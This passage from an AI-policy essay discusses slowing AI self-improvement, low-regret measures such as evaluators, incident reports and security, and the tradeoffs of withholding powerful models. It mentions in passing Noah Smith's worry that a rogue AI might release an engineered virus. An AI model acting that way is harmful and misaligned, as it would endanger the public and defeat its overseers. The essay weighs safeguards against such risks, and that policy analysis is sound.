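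Slowing AI progress also helps against both dangers, if people use the time. In the introduction to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, the blogger Noah Smith worries mainly about engineered viruses and thinks it may hardly matter whether a terrorist or a rogue AI releases one. He suggests that a slowdown could give people time to improve laboratory security and alignment. But a slowdown would not make existing models less useful to an attacker.

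Fist and Khan recommend starting with policies that would do little harm if the danger of automated research turned out to be exaggerated. Evaluators, incident reports and better security meet this standard because they would help prevent break-ins and biological attacks even without an intelligence explosion. Long waiting periods are harder to justify because they would delay useful inventions, including vaccines and security tools, and most of their benefit depends on an intelligence explosion being possible.

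Release pauses have a different drawback. When a company keeps a powerful model to itself, attackers can't use it, but neither can hospitals or power companies that want to find weaknesses in their own software. The company could reduce this drawback by giving trusted defenders early access. It would have to choose them carefully and guard against the model being stolen from any of them, since one stolen copy could undo the pause.
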